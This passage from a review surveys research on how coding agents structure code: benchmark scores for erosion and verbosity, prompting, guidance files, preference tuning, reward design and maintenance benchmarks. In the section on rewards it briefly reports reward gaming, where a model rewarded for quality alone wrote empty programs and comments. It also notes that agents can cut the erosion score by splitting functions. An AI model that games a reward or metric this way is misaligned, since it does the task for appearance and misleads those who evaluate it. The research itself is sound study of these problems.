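The seven-part reporting program is better than the 12 subclasses mainly because it is easier to extend when the company later wants a fifth format. Most benchmarks end before any such change is requested. Needle in the Repo includes short sequences of requests, but its agents start from projects that people have already organised. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then repeatedly extend them.

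The researchers wrote the benchmark's 36 problems by hand. Each has three to eight steps, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets an empty folder and a description of a program. At each later one, it gets new requirements and the code it left behind, but not its earlier conversation, so it has to work out its own design from the code. The descriptions cover only what the program should do when run, so the agent can divide the code into files, classes and functions as it likes. Hidden tests check the new requirements and all the earlier ones.

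### A search tool in five steps

One problem is a tool that searches source code according to a list of rules:

| Step | What the tool must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or for text patterns |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
| 3 | Match the structure of code, such as any call to a given function |
| 4 | Select pieces of code by type, and fix matches automatically |
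| 5 | Search Go, Rust and Java files |

An agent that writes Python-specific details into its search code at step 1 has to restructure that code at step 2, and probably again at step 5. If it keeps each language's details in one place, supporting a new language mostly means adding code. Languages and kinds of rule vary independently, as formats and destinations do in the reporting program.

The first description gives an agent some reason to prepare for other languages, even though it mentions only Python. Each rule can have a `languages` field, and the only value allowed in it is "python". A careful programmer would wonder whether the field is there because other languages will be added later.

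At step 3, the agent has to fit a new kind of rule into a program that already handles two. Orlanski, in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, compares several agents' solutions, from an earlier version of the benchmark, with the design Orlanski would have chosen. In simplified form:

```python
def find_matches(text, rules, language):
    for rule in rules:
        if language in rule.languages:
            yield from rule.matches(text, language)
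```

Each rule is an object that does its own matching, so this function doesn't have to change when someone adds a new kind of rule. This is composition, which is also how `Report` uses its format object.

GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a function of more than 140 lines with separate code for each kind of rule. The function assembled the record describing a match in four places, so a change to the output would need four edits. Claude Opus 4.5 did better, adding one branch to its existing function and putting the new matching logic in a separate class.

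Orlanski later found that GPT-5.3 Codex had started with a good design and then bypassed it. At step 1, the program's two kinds of search passed their results to the same code, which built every record. At step 3, the model wrote a completely separate path for the new kind of rule.

In another problem, the agent writes a program that evaluates digital circuits whose signals are 0 or 1, and a later step adds signals with unknown values. Opus 4.5 copied its 150-line `Evaluator` class and adapted the copy into a `ThreeValuedEvaluator`. Two methods are the same in both classes except for the declared types. Either inheritance or composition would have let the classes share that code. Over the eight steps, the program grew from 627 lines to 5,204, all in one file.

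### Two scores for decline

Orlanski and colleagues noticed that agents tend to add new logic to functions that are already complicated, and they measure this with a score called structural erosion. If a function has cyclomatic complexity $C$ (the number of independent paths through it) and $L$ lines of code, its mass is

$$m = C \times \sqrt{L}.$$

The square root makes complexity count for more than length. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

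$$E = \frac{\text{mass of functions with } C > 10}{\text{mass of all functions}}.$$

Suppose a program has three functions. One has a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, so its mass is 16 × √100 = 160. The other two each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, so each has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. Only the first is above the limit, so erosion is 160/(160 + 20 + 20) = 0.80.

In one of the benchmark's problems, a tool for managing computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a `main` function with a complexity of 13 and 38 lines. That was at the first checkpoint. By the eighth and last, it had a complexity of 92 and 240 lines, and its mass had risen from about 80 to about 1,425. At first the function used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the end it read them in a handwritten loop, with a pair of branches like this for each of seven options:

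```python
if tok == "--role":
    role = argv[i + 1]; i += 2
elif tok.startswith("--role="):
    role = tok[len("--role="):]; i += 1
```

The two branches accept `--role admin` and `--role=admin`. One helper function could have handled all seven options.

The other score, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. A line that does both counts once. If 30 of a program's 200 lines are duplicates, 50 match a pattern and 10 of these do both, verbosity is 70/200 = 0.35.

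Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, gives examples of the patterns. One flags loops over `range(len(...))`, like the loop in the first version of `late_customers`. Another flags pairs of comparisons that a programmer could chain in Python. Verbosity therefore mostly measures idiom and copying.

### Agents' code and people's code

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models with a prompt that asked only for a program meeting the description. No agent completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. The standard is harsh because an agent that misses one detail fails that checkpoint and later ones until it fixes the mistake. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when judged only on the tests for new requirements, and 66.8% when judged only on the tests of core features.

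Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program went from 3.6 to 23.7. A growing program normally gains some complex functions, but erosion is a share of the total, so growth alone wouldn't raise it.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in those repositories (0.68 against 0.34) and 2.3 times as verbose (0.44 against 0.19). The human projects also declined less often, with erosion rising in 53% of them.

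The repositories are a demanding standard because they are maintained projects, and many are far larger than anything the agents wrote. In a small command-line program, reading the user's options can easily make up much of the complexity. Erosion grew by 0.026 per checkpoint for agents and by 0.005 per sampled commit for people. These rates are even harder to compare, because a checkpoint always adds features, while the gap between two sampled commits could be one small fix or a year's work.

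Agents may do better when they start from code that people have organised. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (Sagenschneider, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 added or revised 60 business rules, one after another, in two versions of an existing Java application. One version uses the Spring framework, where a new rule normally goes into an existing class. The other uses OfficeFloor, where each rule is a separate function and a configuration file connects the functions. When the agent was given no advice about quality, the finished applications had erosion scores of only 0.09 for Spring and 0.13 for OfficeFloor. However, over half of each application's complexity was there before the agent began.

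### Newer models

The paper's results seemed to show OpenAI's models learning to organise code while Anthropic's did not. Erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 to 0.76 between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Snorkel AI's leaderboard, as it stood in late November 2026, has results for later models. Effort is the setting for how much a model reasons:

| Model | Effort | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
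|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | High | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
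| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The difference between the companies has disappeared. Every later GPT model on the leaderboard has a higher erosion score than GPT-5.5, and the newer Claude models match GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort. Effort can matter as much as the choice of model, so the older runs at high effort aren't strictly comparable with the newer ones. The leaderboard also doesn't list the prompt used for each result, and the prompt can change these scores a great deal.

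Verbosity has improved more clearly. GPT-6 Astra's score of 0.16 is below the human average of 0.19, although its erosion is still well above the human average. The leaderboard lists 205 patterns, compared with 137 in the paper, so the newer verbosity scores may not be exactly comparable either. If they are comparable, models have become better at writing idiomatic code and avoiding duplication, but not at dividing up a program.

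The best result has risen only slightly, from 29 of the 196 checkpoints passed to 32. The leaderboard had no results yet for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for quality. The "anti-slop" prompt ruled out functions that do nearly everything and told the agent to avoid deep nesting, long chains of conditions and unnecessary checks. The "plan-first" prompt told it to plan, write a simple solution and then refactor. These are the average erosion scores over whole runs:

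| Model | Plain prompt | Plan-first | Anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The anti-slop prompt lowered erosion by 34%, 45% and 58%, and verbosity by 28% to 36%. Orlanski and colleagues give two figures for the largest drop in erosion at the start of a run, "up to a third" in the abstract and 62.3% in the results. The table's whole-run figures can't confirm either exactly, but the 58% drop fits 62.3% much better. A third is about right for the drop in verbosity.

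Quality still declined under both prompts, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better scores than it started with. The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. The anti-slop prompt also lowered the share of checkpoints passed by 2.4 percentage points, and the plan-first prompt lowered it by 3.6.

Starting with better code still helps. The anti-slop prompt lowered the erosion score by 0.22 to 0.28. Erosion rises by an average of 0.026 per checkpoint, so an agent with the prompt would take eight to eleven checkpoints to reach the score that an agent without it had at the start. No problem in the benchmark is that long, but real projects can go through hundreds of changes.

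A team could also ask the agent to clean up more often. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested this by having five GPT and Claude models refactor the same code repeatedly. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and later rounds added code and coupling without matching gains. Giving the agent more of the design works better. In *Skeleton Coding* (2026), structural specifications, such as architecture documents and code skeletons, reduced erosion by an average of 24.7% compared with a task description alone, although whoever writes the skeleton has already made the main design decisions.

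In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) stopped erosion from building up. Each time an agent changed code, they automatically sent it a list of the functions it had just changed that had a complexity above 6 and asked it to simplify them. They tried this on 35 of the 36 problems with GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Flash versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1. Average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models, and the messages had no detectable effect on the share of hidden tests the models passed.

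A comparison group got general advice about structure after each change, but no measurements. The advice alone lowered final erosion by 0.13 to 0.38. It brought Haiku 5.5's erosion down to about 0.05, which left little for the measurements to improve. GPT-6 Luna's erosion was still 0.70 with the advice alone, but fell almost to zero with the measurements.

### Do the scores measure taste?

In the three-function example, an agent could reduce erosion from 0.80 to 0 without improving the design. A function's complexity is one more than its number of branches, so the long function, with a complexity of 16, has 15 branches. Splitting it could produce two functions with 8 and 7 branches, and so complexities of 9 and 8. Neither is above 10, so erosion would be 0, but the code would still have all 15 branches.

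To check how much of their result came from splitting of this kind, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained, so most of it came from splitting functions. Those three models also ended up with 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, so they had simplified some of the logic too. Splitting a function is often good design, and Chapados and colleagues judged that 17 of the 20 largest reductions by two of the models had divided the code into named, testable concepts.

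The human repositories give another reason not to equate low erosion with taste. Judged by erosion alone, Haiku 5.5 with a complexity checker would be a far better designer than the maintainers of the scientific libraries scikit-learn and SciPy, which score 0.41 and 0.44. Projects with over 10,000 GitHub stars average 0.37, and hobby projects with under 100 average 0.33. Popularity isn't a measure of design, and large projects have had longer to decline, but the projects programmers value most don't seem to have lower erosion.

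Erosion also does not distinguish inheritance from composition. Every version of the reporting program scores 0, including the one written as a single `run` method, whose complexity is only 6.

Sagenschneider objects that erosion ignores where the complexity is. Ten of the 60 rules in the Java experiment need algorithms with many branches, such as one that standardises phone numbers. Such an algorithm does little harm in its own function, but it raises erosion as much as the same branches would in a function that programmers constantly have to edit. In the Spring version, 62% of the mass above the limit was in the one class that every new rule had to change. The OfficeFloor version had none of its mass above the limit in such a class, yet its average erosion score was higher.

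A good measure of design should also predict how hard the next change will be, and erosion predicted this less well than the number of lines in the program did. Erosion's correlation was −0.02 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.17 with its cost, compared with −0.21 and 0.50 for the number of lines. These correlations don't settle whether bad structure causes later failures. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) traces such failures mainly to inherited bugs.

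In the benchmark's original announcement, Orlanski says the scores cover two "surface properties" and do not measure overall quality. They are more useful as warnings of bad code. Few reviewers would defend a `main` function with a complexity of 92 and seven near-identical pairs of branches, and experienced programmers seem to agree most about code that bad.

A score closer to the reasoning behind "favour composition over inheritance" would measure how much existing code an agent has to change for each new requirement. Sagenschneider measured something similar, the share of all changes made in the most-changed file. When the agent was given no advice about quality, this share was 34% for Spring and 11% for OfficeFloor. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, but also reports that the Spring version, whose code was more concentrated, cost less and took less time.

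## Whether instructions or training can instil a design norm

The prompts that Orlanski and colleagues tried improved the agents' initial code but didn't stop it from getting worse. A prompt leaves the model unchanged, so somebody has to supply it again for the next task. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so a norm learned that way could shape code for people who never mention design.

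### General advice

The easiest method is to add a maxim to the request. In the board-game study by Zhang and colleagues, one line about object-oriented design made GPT-5.4 reorganise its programs. Kadam, who followed the review of 628 studies with a large experiment, got the opposite result. Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models wrote short programs with and without an instruction to write maintainable code, and an automatic checker counted the problems. When each model had one attempt per task, the instruction raised the count for all four by 4.0 to 7.1 problems per thousand lines, from 21 to 29 without it. Complexity and a model judge's ratings hardly changed.

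The two results may be compatible. Kadam's maintainability tasks already included a requirement such as a rule about names or the number of modules, so the extra instruction mostly repeated what the model had been told. The line in the board-game prompt added a subject that the rest of the prompt didn't cover.

More detailed instructions don't reliably produce better design. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises one study in which detailed prompting failed to prevent bloated, tightly coupled code. In another, adding structural requirements, such as fixed layers, lowered agents' test pass rate by an average of 27 percentage points.

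### Asking for a pattern by name

A prompt can also name a specific design. Kjellberg, Fotrousi and Staron (2026), in *Strategies for Guiding LLMs to Use Software Design Patterns*, tested this at the University of Gothenburg with Singleton, one of the 23 patterns in *Design Patterns*. A Singleton is a class that can have only one object, which any part of the program can reach. A program with one shared print queue might use it like this:

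```java
class PrintQueue {
    private static final PrintQueue instance = new PrintQueue();
    private PrintQueue() { }
    public static PrintQueue getInstance() { return instance; }
}
```

The private constructor stops other code from creating a second queue. Kjellberg and colleagues gave 13 models 164 short Java tasks and tried four methods. A program checked each answer for the private constructor, the stored object and the public method that returns it. A model had up to ten tries to include all three, and its score is the average share that it included:

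| What the model received | Models scoring 100% | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to use Singleton | 2 of 13 | 33% | 87% |
| The instruction, and a message when a try failed | 5 of 13 | 72% | 78% |
| The instruction, and a list of missing features | 7 of 13 | 73% | 83% |
| The instruction, the list and two correct examples | 6 of 13 | 85% | 41% |

None of the 13 models used the Singleton pattern unless asked. Given only an instruction to use it, nine scored above 90%, so they evidently knew what a Singleton was.

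The instruction also changed how many tasks the models solved. DeepSeek Coder v2's pass rate fell by 26 percentage points, while Llama 3.3's rose by 34 and GPT-4o Mini's by 56. In *Can we force LLMs to generate the code we really want?*, Staron presents Llama's rise as a sign that enforcing design principles needn't hurt performance. But GPT-4o Mini had solved only 4% of the tasks without the instruction, which is implausibly low for such short exercises. Its original answers were probably in the wrong form, and the new prompt or the extra tries happened to fix that. GPT-5 mini's pass rate, the highest without the instruction, changed by about one point.

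The experiment showed that models could apply a pattern when told to, but not that feedback can teach them "good design habits", as Staron concludes. None of the 164 tasks needed a Singleton. Kjellberg and colleagues chose them for this reason, so that no model would use the pattern by accident, and they acknowledge that they were encouraging redundant patterns. A reviewer with taste would have objected to every answer that scored 100%, because following the instruction meant setting aside any judgement about whether the pattern fitted. A model told to use composition for a company that only prints PDFs might likewise write the seven parts.

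The two examples helped DeepSeek-R1 but halved the small Gemma model's score. *PROBE* (2026) also found that examples had a negligible effect when the prompt already described the required structure in detail. Examples may be more useful when the prompt doesn't name the pattern. In *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, contrasting examples of good and bad designs made models more likely to produce a pattern's structure without being asked for it, though parts were often missing.

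### Guidance files

Instead of repeating advice in every request, a team can put it in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. As *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains, the agent adds the contents to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps them there while it works. OpenAI's Codex has a built-in instruction, reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), that it must obey these files. For the reporting program, the file might contain:

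```
- Put each format in a class with a `render` method.
- Format classes must not mention destinations.
- We expect to add about two formats a year.
```

The last line states a fact rather than a rule. The agent couldn't get this fact from the code, and could use it in cases the rules don't cover. It is a small part of what Naur called the program's theory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this kind of information, supplied by someone who knows the subject and the intended architecture, may help more than making general advice more specific.

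Agents follow many of these instructions and ignore many others. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected guidance files from 268 projects, turned the instructions into automatic checks and ran them on changes agents had made in those projects. Of the 2,053 instructions they could test, agents followed 54% in every relevant change and 37% in none. This split arose partly because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes, but it persisted among those with at least five. Agents followed instructions about architecture only 38% of the time on average, but there were just 40 of these and the difference from other kinds isn't statistically significant.

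These figures measure how often agents followed the instructions, and the files' effect on the code could be smaller. Voria and colleagues did not compare these agents with agents that lacked the file, and an agent told to add type annotations might have added them anyway. About three in ten of the automatic checks they inspected misrepresented the instruction. They could also only test instructions that leave a trace in the code. A check can detect whether a format class mentions a destination, but an instruction such as "don't add structure we won't need" is much harder to check.

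*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on whether a coding agent follows one deliberately trivial instruction in its configuration file. Neither the size of the file nor a conflict with another file made a difference, but compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session. This is a problem for design norms, which have to hold for as long as the program keeps growing.

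Some evidence suggests that projects with guidance files end up with better-structured code. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents, and compared them with similar projects that had not. Among projects where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in those without guidance files or other AI configuration and by 27% in those with them. Warnings from an automatic checker rose by 24% in the first group and 14% in the second. Duplicated code, which is closer to a design question, rose about equally in both groups, by 15% and 14%.

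The projects with instruction files were also more popular, and they may have had stricter reviewers or used better models. Some may have added the files only after the agents arrived. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore offer the link as a hypothesis. In a separate set of company repositories, they found that 74% of such files had never changed since they were added. Such files can stop matching the code, and *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) warns that agents may then rely on the file over the code.

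Giving a model more kinds of information doesn't reliably help. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 rebuild five small Python libraries from guidance files containing every combination of five kinds of information. They compared the numbers of lines, files, functions and branches in each result with those in the original. Step-by-step instructions for rebuilding the library came first or joint first on all four measures. A summary of the original's algorithms and design patterns led on none of them. Each model tried each combination only once per library, and matching counts don't show that two designs are alike.

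Laravel, which makes a framework for web applications, publishes guidance for agents on 19 areas of convention. Its first rule is to match neighbouring files before trying a supposedly better pattern. This is good advice about idiom, and it lets the same guidance work in projects with different habits. But if the program already contained the 12 report subclasses, an agent following this rule would add more of them when asked for a fifth format.

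### Planning and criticism

Splitting the work into steps might produce a good design when a single prompt doesn't. An agent can propose a design before it writes any code, or the result can be criticised in a second pass. In CodeTaste, planning first helped GPT-5.2 a good deal and the other agents much less. He et al. argue that models struggle to design a program and write it at the same time. Their evidence is weak, because their tests were written for the classes in a reference design. Models that chose their own classes failed nearly all the tests, however good the design was.

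Extra steps also need extra calls to the model, so a fair comparison should give a simpler method the same number of calls. Kadam's simpler method is to have the model write four versions independently. A program discards those that fail the visible tests and keeps the one with the fewest and least serious checker warnings. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B, with four calls for every method except the single answer:

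| Method | Problems per 1,000 lines | Complexity per function | Judge's rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Plan, then write | 23.6 | 9.0 | 4.03 |
| Criticise and revise own code | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.21 |
| Revise after a separate reviewer's comments | 23.1 | 8.8 | 4.16 |
| Revise after the checker's findings | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| Best of four versions | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |

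Planning and criticism improve on a single answer but don't clearly beat picking the best of four answers. The results were much the same for the other three models. When people rated a sample of the programs on a five-point scale, every method scored within 0.19 points of picking the best of four.

Sending the checker's findings back to the model removed far more of the problems that the checker counts, but the judge rated the resulting code below best-of-four for all four models. The feedback fixed little beyond what the checker could detect. Similarly, compiler feedback in *PROBE* made code more correct but no closer to the reference solutions.

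Kadam's maintainability tasks are short, so there was little to plan. CodeTaste, with its much larger refactorings, is a better test of whether planning improves design.

A reviewer can only help with problems it finds. Kolhatkar, Akkena and Gehringer (2025), in *WIP*, had GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek review student code with six different prompts and pooled the issues they raised. For any one prompt, each model found between 21% and 64% of the pool. The models found different issues, so a review by a second model may be more useful than another by the first. The pool leaves out anything that all three missed, and newer models would probably find more.

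### Learning from pairs of designs

Preference tuning changes the model itself. A developer collects pairs of answers to the same request, marks the better one in each pair, and trains the model to favour it. If the request is for the reporting program, with new formats expected every year, the developer would mark the design with seven parts as better than the one with 12 subclasses.

A common method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let $g_+$ be the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the better answer, and $g_-$ the same factor for the worse one. Training tries to reduce the loss

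$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + (g_-/g_+)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. Before training, both factors are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the seven parts and halves that of the subclasses, the loss falls to 0.63.

The pair doesn't show the model why the seven parts are better. That program uses composition, but it is also shorter and has fewer classes, and the model might learn to prefer any of these. It would help to add a pair in which the company only ever prints PDFs and a plain function call is better than the seven parts. Composition would then be better in only one of the pairs, and the model would have to use the requests to tell which.

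Kadam describes an easier version of this problem in security. Secure and insecure programs often differ in only a few tokens, so several methods train the model only on those tokens. The two report designs differ almost everywhere, so there is no small set of tokens to train on.

GPT-3.5 judged the answers in CodeUltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences published in 2024. Kadam points out that GPT-3.5 also judged the model trained on those preferences. The reported improvement may therefore mean only that the model learned what GPT-3.5 prefers.

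Kadam's own experiment included measures that the training had not targeted. Kadam trained the two Gemma models on pairs of working programs, marking the program with fewer checker warnings as better. When the tuned 31B model also picked the best of four versions, its code had 15.1 problems per thousand lines, compared with 19.2 for the untuned model using the same method. Complexity per function fell only from 8.9 to 8.7, and the judge's rating rose only from 4.48 to 4.51.

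A team's everyday decisions could also supply preferences. In *Why Teams Should Be Building Coding Taste*, published on the site of Command Code, a company that makes a coding agent, Awais (2026) proposes recording whether developers accept, reject or edit an agent's code. The system would turn that record into rules with confidence scores, such as 0.85 for "Use typed error classes", and apply them to later requests. In effect, it would write a guidance file automatically without changing the model's weights.

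Awais claims that this makes developers five to ten times more productive, but he supports the claim with an invented example rather than data. He also concedes that taste learned this way is "patterns, not reasoning". A rejection can be hard to interpret because the developer may dislike the design or may have decided not to add the feature.

### Rewards for structure

In reinforcement learning, a reward that depends on structure as well as tests gives the model something to learn even when every attempt passes.

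Such a reward might combine the share of tests passed, $T$, with a score from an automatic checker, $C$, and a score from a model judge, $J$. The judge can answer a list of yes/no questions about the code, called a rubric, with $J$ as the share of questions answered yes. *CODESKILL* (2026) calculates its rubric scores this way. The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_T T + w_C C + w_J J,$$

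and *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses a sum of this type, with weights that developers can adjust.

Badly chosen weights can make needless classes pay. Suppose a company only ever prints PDFs, so the best answer is `print_out(make_pdf(rows))`. The weights are 0.4 for tests, 0.2 for the checker and 0.4 for the rubric. Three of the rubric's four questions ask whether the formats, the destinations and the code that joins them are in separate classes, and the fourth asks whether the program is free of unnecessary parts. The checker finds no problems in any attempt, so $C$ is always 1:

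| Attempt | $T$ | $J$ | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function call | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| Seven parts | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | +0.09 |
| Seven parts with a bug | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.82 | +0.01 |

Training on this group would make the best answer less likely and both elaborate programs more likely, including the one that doesn't work. This mistake is easy to make because the number of questions about a quality determines its weight. Whoever wrote this rubric made separation three times as important as simplicity, perhaps without meaning to.

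*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends that rewards based on preferences count structure only when the code works. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a weaker safeguard, which runs the checker only on syntactically valid code. Some condition of this sort is essential. Kadam reports that when the developers of REAL, a training method that rewards both quality and correctness, rewarded quality alone, they got empty programs and comments, which contain nothing for a checker to flag.

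In the example, this safeguard would remove the reward for the buggy program, but the function call would still rank below the working seven-part version. To change that, the rubric would have to cover whether the structure suits the changes the company expects, and judging that requires the taste the training is meant to teach. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), rubrics brought a model judge's scores closer to people's, but they covered whether programs worked and how they looked on screen, which are easier to judge than design.

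Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained three small models with a weighted reward:

$$R = 0.2F + 0.3T + 0.5Q, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{1 + W}.$$

$F$ rewards a correctly formatted answer. $W$ is the total weight of the problems that automatic checkers find, from 0.5 for a trivial problem to 10 for a critical one. If $Q$ covers the whole program at once, a program with no detected problems that fails every test scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while one that passes every test but has a single medium problem (weight 2.5) scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3.5 = 0.64.

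Training with the quality reward didn't lead the models to write only clean but useless programs. Compared with versions trained without it, the average share of tests passed rose from 57% to 69% for Qwen 2.5, barely changed for Llama 3.2, and fell from 31% to 22% for OLMo 2, the smallest of the three. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness didn't suffer, despite the drop for OLMo 2.

In 159 blind comparisons, people preferred the quality-trained Qwen model's code 79% of the time. So the model had learned something people value, as well as how to satisfy the checkers. But in the example that Robeyns and Aitchison print, it mainly tidied the code by dropping an unused import, adding type annotations and handling empty input.

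Kadam tested whether gains carry over to qualities that the reward leaves out. The two Gemma models were rewarded for passing tests without any checker findings. After training, problems per thousand lines fell from 19.2 to 12.9 for the 31B model and from 20.7 to 14.0 for the 26B model, with best-of-four selection used both before and after. Complexity fell by about 5% in both models, and the judge's ratings rose by 0.03 and 0.17 points respectively, so most of the gain was in what the reward measured.

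Other researchers have seldom looked for this kind of transfer. Of the 124 studies of training in Kadam's review, only 15 measured any quality besides correctness and the one the training was meant to improve. None of the experiments described here rewarded a choice such as composition over inheritance and then tested whether the model made the same choice in an unfamiliar program. Researchers could test this by training a model on reporting programs, including some where a function call is best, and then asking it for a game in which weapons and vehicles vary separately.

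AI companies are better placed to run such experiments, but their publications don't make clear what role design plays in training. The Qwen Team's criteria for ranking answers don't mention program structure, and Xiaomi may or may not consider it when comparing solutions. When a new model writes better-organised code, outsiders usually can't tell whether its developer rewarded structure or the model became more capable.

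## Whether poor structure still costs anything when agents do the maintenance

Training a model to organise code better is worthwhile only if good organisation makes later changes easier. There is evidence that it does for human programmers. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which developers wasted 23% of their time on technical debt. It also cites a study of 39 commercial codebases, in which files that scored poorly on CodeScene's checker took considerably longer to develop and had more defects. Agents may not have the same difficulties, and people who think design norms serve only human readers expect poor structure to stop mattering as agents improve.

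### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark that compares how well an agent works on developers' code and on its own. Each of its 100 episodes, drawn from 50 Python projects, is a series of three real changes, such as bug fixes and new features, in their original order. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' versions of the earlier changes and once from its own. The request and the hidden tests are the same both times, and the agent remembers nothing from earlier tasks.

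The researchers ran five agent systems with each of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall drop. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

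A maintainer also wants earlier changes to keep working. When attempts had to pass the tests for those changes too, the success rate was 33.6% on developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own, a gap of 14.0 points. Much of this gap was unavoidable, because in 68% of the pairs the agent's code already failed an earlier test before the new task began. Nobody asked the agents to repair these failures, and they couldn't see the tests. Only 1.9% of the attempts that started from such code passed every test.

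One episode concerns a library that reads patches. The agent had to add a function that reads a patch from a piece of text. In simplified form, the two versions were:

```python
return PatchSet(StringIO(text))      # developers
return PatchSet(text.splitlines())   # agent
```

The developers' version treats the text like an open file. The agent's version uses `splitlines`, which removes the line endings and made the tests fail. The next task was to let `PatchSet` itself accept text. When the agent started from the developers' code, it used `StringIO` and passed. When it started from its own code, it failed again because it followed the existing approach, usually a good habit, and repeated the `splitlines` bug.

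### When the inherited code passes its tests

To separate bad structure from bugs, the researchers looked at the 647 pairs in which the agent's code passed all the earlier tests. They removed 28 pairs because the agent's code already solved the new task or they couldn't check whether it did. On the other 619, agents succeeded 57.0% of the time when they started from their own code and 54.3% when they started from the developers' code. The difference of 2.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. The researchers conclude that agent-written code that passes earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code.

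That conclusion is a little too strong. The 2.7-point figure combines solving the new task with keeping the earlier tests passing. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse when they started from their own code, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage is still possible.

Sorting the pairs by test results can also hide harm from bad structure. Suppose an agent pastes the same code into four places during the first change and updates only three of them during the second. The program now fails a test, so the researchers would attribute trouble with the third change to an inherited bug, even though duplication caused that bug.

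The changes and projects were also small. The median developer patch changed 17 lines in one file, and the median project had 1,744 lines of Python. An agent making changes of this size rarely has to choose between composition and inheritance.

Another episode, closer to a question of design, involved making a scheduling library work with Python 3, which had replaced the function `xrange` with `range`. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent changed the name only inside the function that the tests ran. Both versions passed the tests for this change and the next one. By the third task, other code in the file used `xrange`, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the developers had written that other code for a file in which `xrange` worked. But it shows why programmers prefer to solve a general problem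 in one place.

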